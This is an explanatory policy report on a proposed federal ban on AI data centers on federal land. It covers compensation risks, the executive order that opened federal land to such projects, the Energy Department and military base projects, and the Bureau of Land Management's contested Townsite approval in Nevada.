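Suppose a company is five years into a 50-year lease of Army land and has just finished a 100 MW campus that has not yet opened. The figures below are assumptions and do not come from a real lease.

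The company has paid the Army $40 million and spent $1.2 billion on buildings, power and cooling, and $2.8 billion on servers. After the ban, the servers are worth $1.8 billion for reuse or resale, and the other equipment is worth $200 million. Demolition costs $60 million, but the lease would have required the company to clear the site in 45 years anyway. At 5 percent interest, paying for demolition then is equivalent to paying about $7 million today, so the ban adds about $53 million to the company's demolition costs. The company had expected to net $600 million a year for 15 years, which is worth about $4.56 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent.

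| Claim | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of payments to the Army | $40 million | $40 million |
| Wasted spending | $4.04 billion spent, minus $2 billion recovered, plus $53 million | About $2.1 billion |
| Lost profits | $4.56 billion expected, minus $2 billion recovered, plus $53 million | About $2.6 billion |
| Taking of the buildings | $1.2 billion, minus $200 million recovered | About $1 billion |

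These are alternatives, so the company couldn't add them together. *Mobil Oil* supports the refund, but a company that had already built its campus would want much more. Lost profits are hard to prove for a business that hasn't opened, and they would shrink if the company kept its customers by building elsewhere. Wasted spending seems the most realistic measure. Glendale, one of the banks in *Winstar*, eventually recovered about $381 million on that basis. The takings figure uses construction cost as a rough substitute for market value and leaves out the servers because the company would keep them.

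The company might wait years for its money. Mobil and Marathon won their case ten years after the Outer Banks law passed. But the company could be paid even if Tlaib's bill provided no compensation, because a standing federal fund covers most court judgments against the government.

The cost to taxpayers would depend heavily on when the ban passed. If Congress acted a month after the company signed its lease, the company's claim might cover little more than the first payment and some design work. Federal officials are leasing land in southern Ohio to SB Energy for a 10-gigawatt data center, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land*. It would be 100 times the size of the campus in this example. At the same rates, closing it just after completion would waste about $210 billion. Tlaib could avoid most such claims by banning only new leases, but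 existing data centers would then stay for decades.

### What "permanently" means

Tlaib's office says the bill "permanently bans" large AI data centers on federal land. In practice, this means the ban has no expiry date, whereas Sanders's moratorium would end once Congress passed the laws it calls for.

No Congress can prevent a later one from repealing an ordinary statute. In *Winstar*, Souter traced this principle to the English jurist William Blackstone and quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1810 that it "can never be controverted" for general legislation. The principle allows Tlaib's bill to override the earlier statutes under which agencies lease land to data centers.

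Repeal would still be difficult. It would need majorities in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, plus the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A President could not lift the ban by executive order. Congress could weaken the ban more quietly by exempting one site in a defense bill or by withholding enforcement money for a year.

Congress repealed the Outer Banks Protection Act in 1996, six years after passing it, but in 2000 the government still had to refund the oil companies. Repealing Tlaib's ban likewise wouldn't cancel compensation the government already owed. Companies could apply for new leases, but any that had demolished their data centers would have to rebuild them.

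## Data centers planned on Energy Department sites and military bases

H.R. 9939 would undo a policy President Trump set out in Executive Order 14318, signed on July 23, 2025. The order made federal land available for large AI data centers and sped up the permits they need. The Energy Department has since announced three very large data center campuses on its land. The Pentagon wants to build its own AI data centers and also leases land on its bases to companies for commercial ones.

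### Executive Order 14318

The order covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load, meaning additional demand for electricity, for AI work. It also covers projects that supply them, such as power lines, gas plants and chip factories. A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions, according to the text in the Federal Register:

- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
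- it adds more than 100 MW of load
- it protects national security
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any data center large enough to fall under the order meets the 100 MW condition. The other conditions matter mainly for supporting projects. A gas plant, for example, supplies electricity instead of using it, so it would normally qualify through its cost or a secretary's designation.

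Trump ordered the Interior and Energy departments to offer companies the permits or leases they need at sites that the two secretaries choose. The departments must first consult the industry, and also the Commerce Department about which companies should get the land. Trump gave the Secretary of Defense more discretion, telling him to lease base land to qualifying projects "as and when" he considers it necessary or desirable. Companies must compete for these leases, which must support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs.

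Much of the order aims to shorten reviews. As NOTUS pointed out in its report on Paducah, these reviews give outside groups more chances to stop projects on federal land. The order gave agencies 10 days to list their existing exemptions from environmental review that could help data centers, and it directed the White House's Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones.

Federal financing will also trigger fewer environmental reviews. The order presumes that a loan or grant covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't give the government enough control over the project to require a review. A company building a $10 billion data center could therefore borrow $4.9 billion from the government, and the loan alone would normally not trigger a review. The presumption makes less difference for a data center on federal land, because the lease is also a federal decision and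 can itself trigger a review.

Other parts of the order deal with particular permits:

- **Timetables.** Qualifying projects can join a program known as FAST-41, in which a federal council publishes a schedule for a project's permits and coordinates the agencies involved. Once a project has full status in the program, opponents have two years to sue instead of the usual six.
- **Endangered species.** Agencies normally consult wildlife officials about each project that may harm a protected species. Under the order they consult once about the construction work that data centers have in common, for the next ten years.
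- **Wetlands and rivers.** The Army had 180 days to decide whether data center projects need a standard nationwide permit of their own.
- **Polluted land.** EPA must quickly identify Superfund and other contaminated sites for data centers, and write guidance to speed up their reuse. It must also revise its rules under the Clean Air Act and other pollution laws to speed up permits.

An executive order can't override a statute, and this one requires agencies to act within existing law, so H.R. 9939 would prevail over it if Congress passed the bill. A future President could also revoke the order, just as Trump used it to revoke an earlier one by President Biden. Revoking it would not cancel leases that companies had already signed, so opponents who want existing data centers removed would still need a bill like Tlaib's.

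### From 16 candidate sites to three campuses

The Energy Department started looking for data center sites before Trump signed the order. In April 2025 it named 16 candidates in 14 states. Seven of them are Superfund sites, according to Fierce Network. That July the department picked four to offer first, which the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* lists as Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Paducah in Kentucky.

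The largest project so far is at the former Portsmouth uranium plant in southern Ohio, which is not one of those four sites. The department announced the 10-gigawatt (10,000 MW) data center in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Savannah River and Paducah followed in the summer. The table shows the plans as the department and the companies announced them.

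| Site | Data center | New power supply | Main companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | Up to 10 GW, of which 9.2 GW is gas | SoftBank, SB Energy |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, plus 2.6 GW of batteries | Brookfield, NextEra |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | 2 GW of gas and nuclear | Amentum, DC Blox |

Together the three data centers could draw 12.8 GW, enough to power about 10 million households. Nearly four-fifths of that would be at Portsmouth, so the program's size depends heavily on whether SB Energy can build there at close to the announced scale.

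The gas plants in the Portsmouth agreement are to receive $33.3 billion in Japanese funding under a trade and investment agreement, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet. A ban would therefore disrupt a deal with a foreign government as well as a lease. SB Energy has also promised to pay for faster clean-up of the old plant. H.R. 9939 requires clean-up too, but stopping the data center would presumably end SB Energy's contribution and leave the department to pay for the work, which would probably take longer.

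### Paducah, Kentucky

The Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant dates from 1952 and enriched uranium until 2013. Contamination was discovered in 1988, and the clean-up that began the next year is still going on. EPA listed the plant as a Superfund site in 1994 because hazardous and radioactive waste had polluted the soil and water, according to *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant* (Niemeyer, 2026).

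On November 4, 2025, the Department of Energy asked companies for offers to build and power AI data centers there (*U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, 2025). Offers were due by January 30. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the department said it preferred innovative power sources such as nuclear and geothermal. The project it chose will run mainly on natural gas, though the companies say they may add more advanced sources later.

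The department announced the winners on July 29, 2026, six days after Tlaib introduced her bill. Companies would invest more than $100 billion, all of it private, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The project is expected to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

Brookfield would finance, build and run the data center, and NextEra would build and own the gas plant and batteries. Big Rivers Electric Corporation would supply wholesale power, and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative would deliver it to the campus. The city utility, Paducah Power System, is a "community supporter", which seems to mean it backs the project without supplying power.

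#### The land deal

The Department of Energy plans to lease about 785 acres, a little over a fifth of its 3,555-acre site. *CX-270971* (2026), a department notice dated May 4, cites the Hall Amendment, a law that lets the department lease land at facilities it is closing or converting. These leases normally last no more than 10 years, but the Energy Secretary can include an option to renew for longer if this serves national security or the public interest. A company investing $100 billion would surely insist on such an option.

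The Hall Amendment also allows rent below market value and lets a tenant pay part of it in services. The department's notice and announcements don't include the rent or the length of the Paducah lease. If Congress passed a ban, the company's claim for damages would depend on what it had paid and how long it had a right to stay.

The notice also cites a section of the Superfund law on transferring contaminated federal land. The section generally requires the government to disclose the hazardous substances it knows were there and to promise to do any further clean-up that proves necessary. Such a promise in the lease would give Brookfield some protection against claims over the old uranium plant's waste.

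The project needs 1,100 acres, 315 more than the department plans to lease. A July fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), the companies' name for the project, lists 600 acres for the data center, 200 for the gas plant and 300 for the batteries. If all 600 of the data center's acres are within the leased parcel, the remaining 185 could not hold all of the gas plant or all of the batteries.

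Some of the power equipment will therefore probably be outside the parcel. The department says only that it will be "at or near" the campus, which could mean other Energy Department land or private land nearby. H.R. 9939 bans infrastructure on federal land, so if NextEra puts the gas plant on private land, the bill could stop the data center but still let the plant sell electricity to the regional grid.

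#### Power and water

The department says the project will have more generation and storage than the campus needs, so the surplus can go to the grid and help lower bills. Brookfield describes 4.6 GW of "dedicated generation resources" for the 1.8 GW campus, but this figure exaggerates the surplus because it combines 2 GW of gas with 2.6 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. If the batteries can run at full power for four hours, as many grid batteries can, they could supply the full campus for just under six hours.

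The gas plant alone would exceed the campus's maximum demand by 200 MW, or about 10 percent. A single large gas turbine can produce more than that, so shutting one down for maintenance could eliminate the margin. The surplus would be larger whenever the campus ran below its maximum. A surplus is plausible, but it would be much smaller than readers might infer from the headline figure.

The timing is a bigger problem because the data center could open as early as 2028, while the gas plant would not open before 2032. Until then, the data center would need electricity from somewhere else, presumably the existing grid. The companies say they will build in stages and that the data center will pay for the new power and equipment it needs. That should limit the cost to other customers if the contract is well written. When the department announced the project, Kentucky's Public Service Commission,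 which regulates utilities, still had to approve the power agreement.

That approval gives the state some control over a project on land it cannot zone. *Republicans are applauding a massive Kentucky data center project* (James, 2026) reports that Gov. Andy Beshear, a Democrat, says he was not kept informed about the deal. But the commission could reject or change the power agreement, and a campus this large can't easily operate without it.

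The companies expect the data center and gas plant to use less than 5 million gallons of water a day, and compare this with the 30 million gallons that the uranium plant was designed to take from the Ohio River. But that plant closed in 2013, so the project would increase the amount now taken from the river. The data center's cooling would mostly recirculate the same water, and much of the demand may come from the gas plant.

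#### Environmental review

The department applied a categorical exclusion (the "CX" in the title of the May notice) to the lease, which means the lease needed no detailed environmental study. Leasing the parcel doesn't disturb any soil by itself, but it allows a 1.8 GW data center to go ahead. Later federal permits for the project may still require a study.

Protect McCracken County, a residents' group, wants an independent assessment of the data center together with the nuclear fuel projects planned at and near the site. Erica Moore, who helped start the group, told Niemeyer that "nobody's doing it" and that the group's main concern was building on a Superfund site. She said the group doesn't oppose development in general.

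Paducah's mayor, George Bray, replied that an independent study wasn't really "in the cards". He said the federal government controls the site and nobody had settled who would pay for a study or choose the firm. He thought local regulation could still protect people, but he also compared the projects to a train going downhill, with the Energy Department leasing the land and choosing the partners. This suggests he doesn't expect the city to have much influence over the main decisions.

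#### What the companies have built

The companies had probably built little, if anything, by late 2026. Their July fact sheet describes the project as "still in the early stages" and refers to "potential designs". The Department of Energy's August post, *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026), describes the campus entirely in the future tense.

The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but Brookfield says 2032. Brookfield's date seems more realistic for the whole project, since the fact sheet gives 2032 as the earliest date for the gas plant.

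### The Pentagon's own AI data centers

The Pentagon has asked Congress for $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The money would pay for data centers at several sites and the first AI supercomputers for them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The government would own the computers, and the buildings would be hardened against attack and approved for highly classified intelligence work. The Pentagon now pays for separate clusters of graphics processors, an approach it wants to replace with a single planned system.

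At Paducah's cost per megawatt, which includes the power supply, $29.5 billion would buy about 530 MW of data centers. Secure military buildings probably cost more, so the actual capacity could be much lower. Even so, most of the new sites would probably exceed the 20 MW in Tlaib's hardware test, and a smaller site could still meet the test for running AI at scale.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, requests $350 billion, including funding for the AI Arsenal, on top of $1.1 trillion in ordinary annual funding. The Pentagon expected Congress to provide the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to pass some budget bills by a simple majority. The AI Arsenal would cost more than the $26.2 billion that the same package requests for air and space superiority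 combined.

The budget also has a new $4.2 billion line for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", funded entirely through reconciliation, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. This line may overlap with the AI Arsenal, so adding the two sums could count some money twice.

Congress had not provided the money by early July 2026, and the prospects were poor. Novelly (2026) reported in June, in *'A terrible risk'*, that Senate appropriators doubted another defense reconciliation bill would pass. Lackey (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that leading Republicans on the appropriations committees also opposed the idea. Their opposition is a serious obstacle because the President's party would have to pass such a bill almost alone.

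The White House sent Congress a separate emergency request for $87.6 billion on June 24, largely because of the war with Iran. Lackey found no dedicated money in it for the AI software that Trump's directives require. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military, an interest the article acknowledges. Still, the budget figures are clear enough that, for now, a lack of money looks like a greater threat to the AI Arsenal than Tlaib's bill.

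### Commercial data centers on military bases

A data center on land leased from a military base does not have to do any military work. The military may benefit from rent, a better power supply or a share of the computing. Trump's order requires leases to support the military's "energy, workforce, and mission needs", which is broad enough to cover a data center that pays for a new substation and otherwise serves ordinary customers.

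In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to propose data centers on about 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. Tlaib's cosponsors represent districts in two of these states, Arizona and New Jersey. The Air Force had concluded that private companies were best placed to build the data centers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

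The Army also asked companies for ideas. It received 200 proposals and by June 2026 was moving ahead with data centers and other projects, according to Myers (2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). By July, the Pentagon was leasing land on bases to companies for data centers, according to a Politico report summarized in Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026). The Army's leases can run for 50 years, so today's decisions could still bind commanders decades from now.

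Members of Congress have started to object, though generally without asking for a ban. In June, the House's defense spending bill gained language requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed adding much more detailed conditions to the House's annual defense policy bill. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026) would bar the Secretary of Defense from letting a company build or run a data center unless the Secretary first sent Congress a written certification, apparently at least 90 days ahead. The certification would have to describe the data center's military use and state whether the company would also sell computing to others.

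Several of Garamendi's conditions deal with problems specific to bases. The company could not draw on the base's emergency power without the commander's written permission. The Pentagon would have to study whether noise and light would interfere with flying or night training, and certify that the military was unlikely to need the land for 50 years. It would also have to check for risky foreign hardware and software.

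The amendment would be strict in practice, because the secretary would have to determine that the data center "poses no risk to national defense", and an official could hardly say that honestly about any large building on a base. The requirement might also apply to the Pentagon's own data centers, because it covers any agreement that authorizes a company to "construct, operate, or maintain" one. That would seem to include an ordinary construction contract for the AI Arsenal.

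Garamendi would also require annual reports after a data center opened, which would cover whether the Pentagon was considering a "kick out" clause. Such a clause would let the military remove a data center that threatened its operations or harmed nearby communities. This is much narrower than Tlaib's proposal because it would apply to one data center at a time and only after a problem arose. A company could also factor the risk into the price of its lease from the start.

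### What H.R. 9939 would stop

H.R. 9939 would stop all three Energy Department campuses if its definitions match those of the June amendment. The smallest, Savannah River, would be 50 times the amendment's 20 MW threshold. A data center must need more than 100 MW for AI to qualify under Trump's order, so the ban would also cover every qualifying data center on federal land, including military bases.

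| Project | Probable effect of H.R. 9939 |
|---|---|
| Data centers at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River | Banned |
| Gas plants serving them | Banned on federal land; allowed on private land |
| Batteries at Paducah and a reactor at Savannah River | Unclear on federal land; allowed on private land |
| AI Arsenal data centers on bases | Banned, unless the final text exempts them |
| Commercial data centers on bases | Banned |
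| Military computing rented from data centers on private land | Allowed |

It is unclear whether the bill would cover the batteries and the reactor, because neither is on the reported list of associated infrastructure, which may not be complete. The uranium enrichment projects at Paducah could go ahead either way, because they are meant to make reactor fuel rather than serve the data center.

How much agencies would have to remove depends on when the ban passes. A ban passed in late 2026 would mostly have required them to cancel plans and leases, and perhaps undo some site work. By 2028 computers could be running at Paducah, and by 2032 the agency would have to order Brookfield to demolish a finished campus.

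The later bills cover only public lands, so they would not affect any of these data centers. If Congress passed one of those bills instead of Tlaib's, the Pentagon could continue leasing land on its bases, and the Energy Department could go ahead with all 12.8 GW.

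## Data centers proposed on Bureau of Land Management land

BLM has approved only one data center on its land, the Townsite project near Boulder City, Nevada. That approval lasted less than four months. Companies have filed at least 16 more applications for data centers on BLM land, most with little publicity. H.R. 9939 and the later, narrower bills all cover this land, so any of them would stop these projects if it passed.

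### From a solar farm to a data center

Townsite began as a small solar farm in the Eldorado Valley, a part of the Mojave Desert inside Boulder City's limits. The nearest homes are about three miles away, according to States Newsroom. In September 2023, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved up to 19 MW of solar panels, with batteries, on 76 acres there. The agency counted the project toward President Biden's goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035.

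The developer, Townsite Solar 2 LLC, then did nothing with the land for two years. In November 2025 it asked BLM to amend its right-of-way so that it could build a data center instead, according to the *Notice of Appeal and Petition for Stay* (2026) that the Center for Biological Diversity and the Sierra Club filed jointly. The company's parent is a Houston hedge fund firm.

In January 2026, Townsite Solar 2 also applied to lease 88 acres of city-owned land next to the federal site. In May, the city's planning commission heard hours of testimony against the plan and voted 6–1 to recommend that the city council reject it, according to Nevada Policy's *Federal Land, Local Consequences* (2026). The council never voted. The company withdrew its city application on July 7 because it now had federal approval, Solis (2026) reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to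 federal land*.

The company applied to BLM for the federal site two months before it applied to the city. It seems to have pursued both sites at once and told residents about only one. Opponents often describe the federal site as a way around the city's refusal, but that account doesn't quite fit the dates.

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) approved the Townsite data center on June 26, 2026, and posted the decision documents online the same day. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) dates the approval to July, probably because the city learned of it early that month and BLM announced it later in July. BLM's notice, *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026), confirms the June date and lists the site as 88.5 acres. The environmental groups' appeal describes 81 acres for the data center and 4 for a road and power lines. The solar farm covers 76 acres.

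### How BLM reused the solar review

An agency can sometimes reuse an old environmental review for a new project. BLM does this through a Determination of NEPA (National Environmental Policy Act) Adequacy, a checklist that records why the earlier study is good enough. At Townsite, BLM used one to apply the 2023 solar study to the data center, without a new study or any public comment.

BLM found the data center "essentially like" the solar farm because both would occupy the same place, take about as long to build and belong to the same parent company. Both were also industrial uses with mostly electrical equipment and would be "visually geometric and less than 30 feet in height". Much of this description would also fit a grocery store, as Heatmap's *How the Trump Administration Turned a Solar Farm Into a Data Center* pointed out.

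The table compares the two projects. Figures for construction time come from the law firm Beatty & Wozniak, and the rest come from the appeal. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

| | Solar farm | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generates up to 19 MW | Uses up to 167 MW |
| Batteries | Up to 35 MW | 70 MW |
| Construction time | 12 months | 18 months |
| Water for construction | 25 acre-feet | More than 560 acre-feet |
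| Water per year afterward | 2 to 3 acre-feet | About 2 acre-feet |
| Planned life | 30 years | At least 50 years |

BLM's comparison of the data center with the solar farm is most convincing on the effects on land, since either project would have fenced off roughly 80 acres of desert tortoise habitat. *Bureau of Land Management Approves First-Ever AI Data Center on Public Lands* (2026), a hostile account from Our Public Lands and Waters, concedes that the solar farm would also have ended public access and destroyed habitat.

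The comparison doesn't hold for electricity, because the site was going to add power to the grid and would instead draw almost nine times that amount, more than three times Boulder City's peak demand. BLM also had no estimate of the data center's noise. It said the difference for wildlife "could be minor" because the area already had a quarry, a highway and a shooting range. That may be true, but the 2023 study couldn't support it, because that study covered solar panels, which make very little noise.

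The appeal's figure for water use during construction is probably near the upper limit, because it assumes the company would use 500,000 gallons every day for a year to keep down dust. BLM replied that the water would be treated wastewater from the city's plant, which otherwise evaporates in ponds instead of returning to Lake Mead. This is a good answer as long as the plant supplies the water, but if it doesn't, the plan allows the company to buy from unnamed commercial sources within 50 miles.

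Once running, the data center would use about 2,000 gallons of water a day, roughly as much as seven American households. Its cooling system would be filled once with up to 400,000 gallons of a water and antifreeze mixture, which it would recirculate. Water use during operation is therefore one of the weaker objections to this data center.

The appeal also seems to exaggerate the size of the buildings, describing four of 300,000 square feet each, covering more than 27 acres. Boulder City's appeal gives 300,000 square feet, or about 7 acres, for all four together, in a passage quoted by The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). The smaller figure is probably right, though buildings of that size would still be very different from rows of solar panels.

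### The appeals board stops the project

The city council voted unanimously in July to appeal, and the two environmental groups filed their own appeal on July 27. Both appeals went to the Interior Board of Land Appeals. Headlines about a "judge" halting the project refer to one of the board's administrative judges, and no federal court had ruled on it.

The environmental groups argued that a checklist can't replace a study nobody has done. They cited *Pennaco Energy v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2004), in which a federal appeals court upheld the board's rejection of a similar shortcut. BLM had relied on a study of ordinary oil and gas drilling to cover an unconventional way of extracting gas, which had different and greater effects, though the two kinds of gas well had more in common than a solar farm and a data center do.

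On September 1, Judge David Gunter issued a stay suspending the approval while the board considered the appeals. To get a stay, an appellant must show that it will probably win and that it faces immediate, irreparable harm. The board also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest.

Gunter found that the groups would probably succeed because BLM had likely acted "arbitrarily or capriciously" in treating the projects as substantially the same. He noted that no BLM document had ever analyzed the environmental harms of a data center, according to the Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land*. The basic problem with the approval was that BLM had no earlier data center study to draw on.

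He also criticized BLM for describing both construction periods as "12 to 18 months". Beatty & Wozniak explain that this wording hid a 50 percent increase.

The developer warned that a stay would damage the project's standing with investors and might force the company to abandon it. Gunter treated this harm as a temporary delay and weighed it against the $2.3 million a year that Boulder City stood to lose. Counting that money is slightly odd, because the city would have earned it by hosting the data center on its own land, and its planning commission had voted against that. City officials had a better complaint when they said the city would still have to pay for road maintenance and for connecting the site to water and sewers.

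On the public interest, Gunter accepted that AI infrastructure is important to the country but said nobody had shown that this data center was. Townsite's size supports his point, since at 167 MW it would be about one-sixtieth the size of the campus planned at Portsmouth, Ohio.

Within weeks, BLM asked the board to set aside the approval so that the agency could reconsider the application, according to Groetzinger (2026, *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?*). Groetzinger (2026, *New Interactive Map Tracks Data Center Applications in the West*) reported that around October 20 a judge sent the project back to BLM for a proper environmental review. Groetzinger is the communications director of the Center for Western Priorities, which opposes these projects.

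Because BLM withdrew its approval, the board seems never to have made a final ruling on the merits. The stay should still discourage other BLM offices from converting solar permits this way. In April, the energy company Clearway had asked to change its application for a Nevada solar farm to one for a data center and gas plant. It withdrew the request in July, which the Center for Western Priorities attributes to the outcry over Townsite.

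Ethan Blevins, a lawyer at the libertarian Pacific Legal Foundation, told the Boulder City Review in September that BLM could still add to its study, take comments and then approve the data center "regardless of local opposition". New Interior Department rules from February 2026 may make the second attempt easier by giving companies more scope to prepare environmental documents themselves. The developer has promised a comprehensive review. On December 2, KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) still described the project as facing legal and environmental scrutiny.

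Nevada could make the site less attractive in the meantime. Gov. Joe Lombardo has said the company can't transfer the tax break it received for the solar farm to the data center. A legislative committee has agreed to draft a bill to consider a statewide pause on data centers and cut back their tax breaks. The 2027 legislature would have to pass the bill for it to become law.

If Congress passed H.R. 9939 now, the bill would end the Townsite application without requiring any demolition, because the stay came before construction began. The company would presumably keep its 2023 permission to build the solar farm.

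### How many more are waiting

Nobody outside BLM knows exactly how many data centers have been proposed on its land. The agency's records have no category for data centers, and companies often file early applications without a project name. Two groups outside the agency have searched the records and got different results.

In September 2026, *The Washington Sun* found at least 12 proposals for data centers or related projects, covering 17,600 acres in Arizona, Idaho, Nevada, Oregon, Utah and Wyoming. Local officials and advocates in all of those states except Nevada told the newspaper they hadn't known about many of the proposals, according to Planetizen's summary, *Trump is considering data centers on 6 states' public land* (2026).

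The Center for Western Priorities counted 35 active cases in the same six states, using BLM data from October 16. It classified 17 as data center campuses and 13 as supporting projects such as roads, water pipes and power lines, and couldn't classify the other five. Together, the 35 cases cover more than 24,000 acres. In November, the center repeated the campus and supporting-project figures in Groetzinger (2026), *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, but left out the five unclassified cases.

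The count rose from 12 to 35 in a month probably because the center searched more widely, not because companies filed 23 new applications. The center searched first for words such as "hyperscale" and "gigasite" and then for the names of known developers. Each search produced about 300 results, most of them irrelevant. "SMR", for example, can mean a small modular reactor but also appears in old radio licenses. The center checked every result against company records and news reports.

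The count of 17 campuses could be too high or too low. Some appear to share a site and may be parts of one project. But the search would miss an unnamed application from an unknown company, and BLM often records early applications as covering zero acres. The 17 seem to include Townsite, since the center wrote later in October of "at least 16 more".

A few very large proposals account for much of the land:

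- **Project Beehive, Utah.** Valar Atomics, a nuclear startup, wants more than 9,000 acres in the east of the state for a data center with its own small modular reactors. Groetzinger notes that no company has yet deployed such reactors commercially.
- **Twin Falls, Idaho.** A developer has applied for a 3,700-acre campus outside the city. In late October, BLM was reportedly considering whether to approve it.
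- **Copia's sites.** This developer has filed 16 proposals for sites and infrastructure in five states. One involves a 2,520-acre parcel near Las Vegas.

If the center's total includes all three of these areas, they make up more than 60 percent of it. The total therefore depends heavily on a few ambitious plans, the largest of which relies on unproven power plants. Companies can withdraw their applications, as Clearway did, and BLM can refuse them. Even if BLM approved every application, the projects would cover about 0.01 percent of its land.

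These projects would nevertheless be much larger than Townsite. The Twin Falls campus alone would cover more than 40 times as much land, and opponents there would have to start a new appeal. Under H.R. 9939, they wouldn't have to fight each project separately.

### The Montana-sized area

Companies have so far applied for roughly one in every 3,900 acres of the Montana-sized area that the US Geological Survey study identified in July as potentially suitable for data centers.

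The study is about placing AI data centers alongside energy infrastructure on federal public lands. Proximity to power is a sensible first criterion, since data centers need a great deal of it and new transmission lines are slow and expensive to build. But a site with access to power can still be unsuitable for other reasons. Townsite, for example, has a substation and a large solar farm nearby, but the whole site is tortoise habitat.

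The study doesn't set land aside for data centers or give any company permission to build. A developer would still have to apply, and BLM would have to check its land-use plan and carry out an environmental review. The study may be more useful to officials deciding where to invite applications, as President Trump ordered the Interior Department to do in July 2025.

### Does the law allow it?

The Townsite appeals were mainly about the missing environmental review. A broader question is whether BLM can grant a right-of-way for a commercial data center at all. The Federal Land Policy and Management Act doesn't list data centers among the purposes for which BLM can grant one, including water systems, pipelines, power generation and transmission, communications, roads and railroads.

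The list ends with a catch-all for other facilities "which are in the public interest". Groetzinger argues that BLM would have to rely on this clause, that no court has applied it to a data center, and that data centers mainly benefit private companies.

The last of these arguments is the weakest. Private companies also profit from the pipelines, solar farms and phone towers that BLM approves by right-of-way, so private profit alone can't disqualify a project. BLM could also cite the national demand for AI, which even Judge Gunter accepted was important.

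The rest of the clause would be harder for BLM to satisfy, because it covers only "necessary" facilities that "require" a right-of-way over public land. A pipeline between two towns may have no route that avoids public land, but a data center can usually go on private land. Lauren Bogard, the center's deputy director, draws a similar contrast with mining and drilling, which have to take place where the minerals are. A developer in Nevada could reply that the state has little private land to choose from.

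BLM might avoid relying on the catch-all by classifying a data center as a communications facility. BLM has written that Townsite's servers would "disseminate" data as well as store and process it, which supports this reading a little. But most of an AI data center's work is computation, and the same reading would cover almost any building with an internet connection and enough computers.

BLM doesn't seem to have answered the argument publicly. Its notice of the Townsite approval cites President Trump's order and the "growing role of public lands" in supporting infrastructure but names no provision of the land act, and the order can't substitute for one. According to Groetzinger, BLM has never formally determined that data centers are a lawful use of public land.

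A ruling against BLM would give opponents a fairer process and some delay, but it wouldn't keep data centers off the agency's land. A different part of the act, Title III, lets BLM issue leases and permits for nearly any use consistent with federal law, according to a Nature Conservancy policy brief. BLM already uses such leases and permits for marinas, farms and equipment yards. Its rules for these leases generally require a published notice, so a town in Boulder City's position would find out in time to object.

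H.R. 9939 would block both methods. A company resisting the bill's removal order might still argue that a right-of-way isn't a lease, but the Bureau of Land Management (2024) has weakened that argument by defining a right-of-way "grant" to include leases, easements, licenses and permits. Tlaib could remove the doubt by adding "right-of-way" to the order.

The environmental groups' appeal cited the land act only to argue that BLM must involve the public and local officials in its decisions. Nada Culver, who was BLM's second-in-command under President Biden, told Heatmap that consulting local governments first "sits at the heart" of the act. BLM could satisfy that requirement by holding hearings and still approve the data center.

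### Calls for a moratorium

Rep. Dina Titus, a Democrat whose district includes Boulder City, wrote to BLM on July 8 to demand public consultation on data centers (Titus, 2026). On September 24, Titus, Rep. Jared Huffman of California and 13 other members of Congress sent Interior Secretary Doug Burgum 18 questions, including whether the public would have a say on the remaining proposals. They asked for answers by October 8.

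In a November 18 letter to Burgum and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins, who oversees the Forest Service, 115 conservation, community and faith groups called for an immediate moratorium on new commercial data centers on public lands. They objected that the administration was going ahead before settling whether the law allows this use.

The groups asked for much less than Tlaib did. Their moratorium would not apply to military bases or Energy Department sites. It would cover only new commercial projects, so it would not affect government supercomputers or require any demolition. Burgum and Rollins could impose it without Congress, but the President has ordered them to do the opposite, and a later secretary could lift it just as easily.

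## The backers' charges against the President's AI policy

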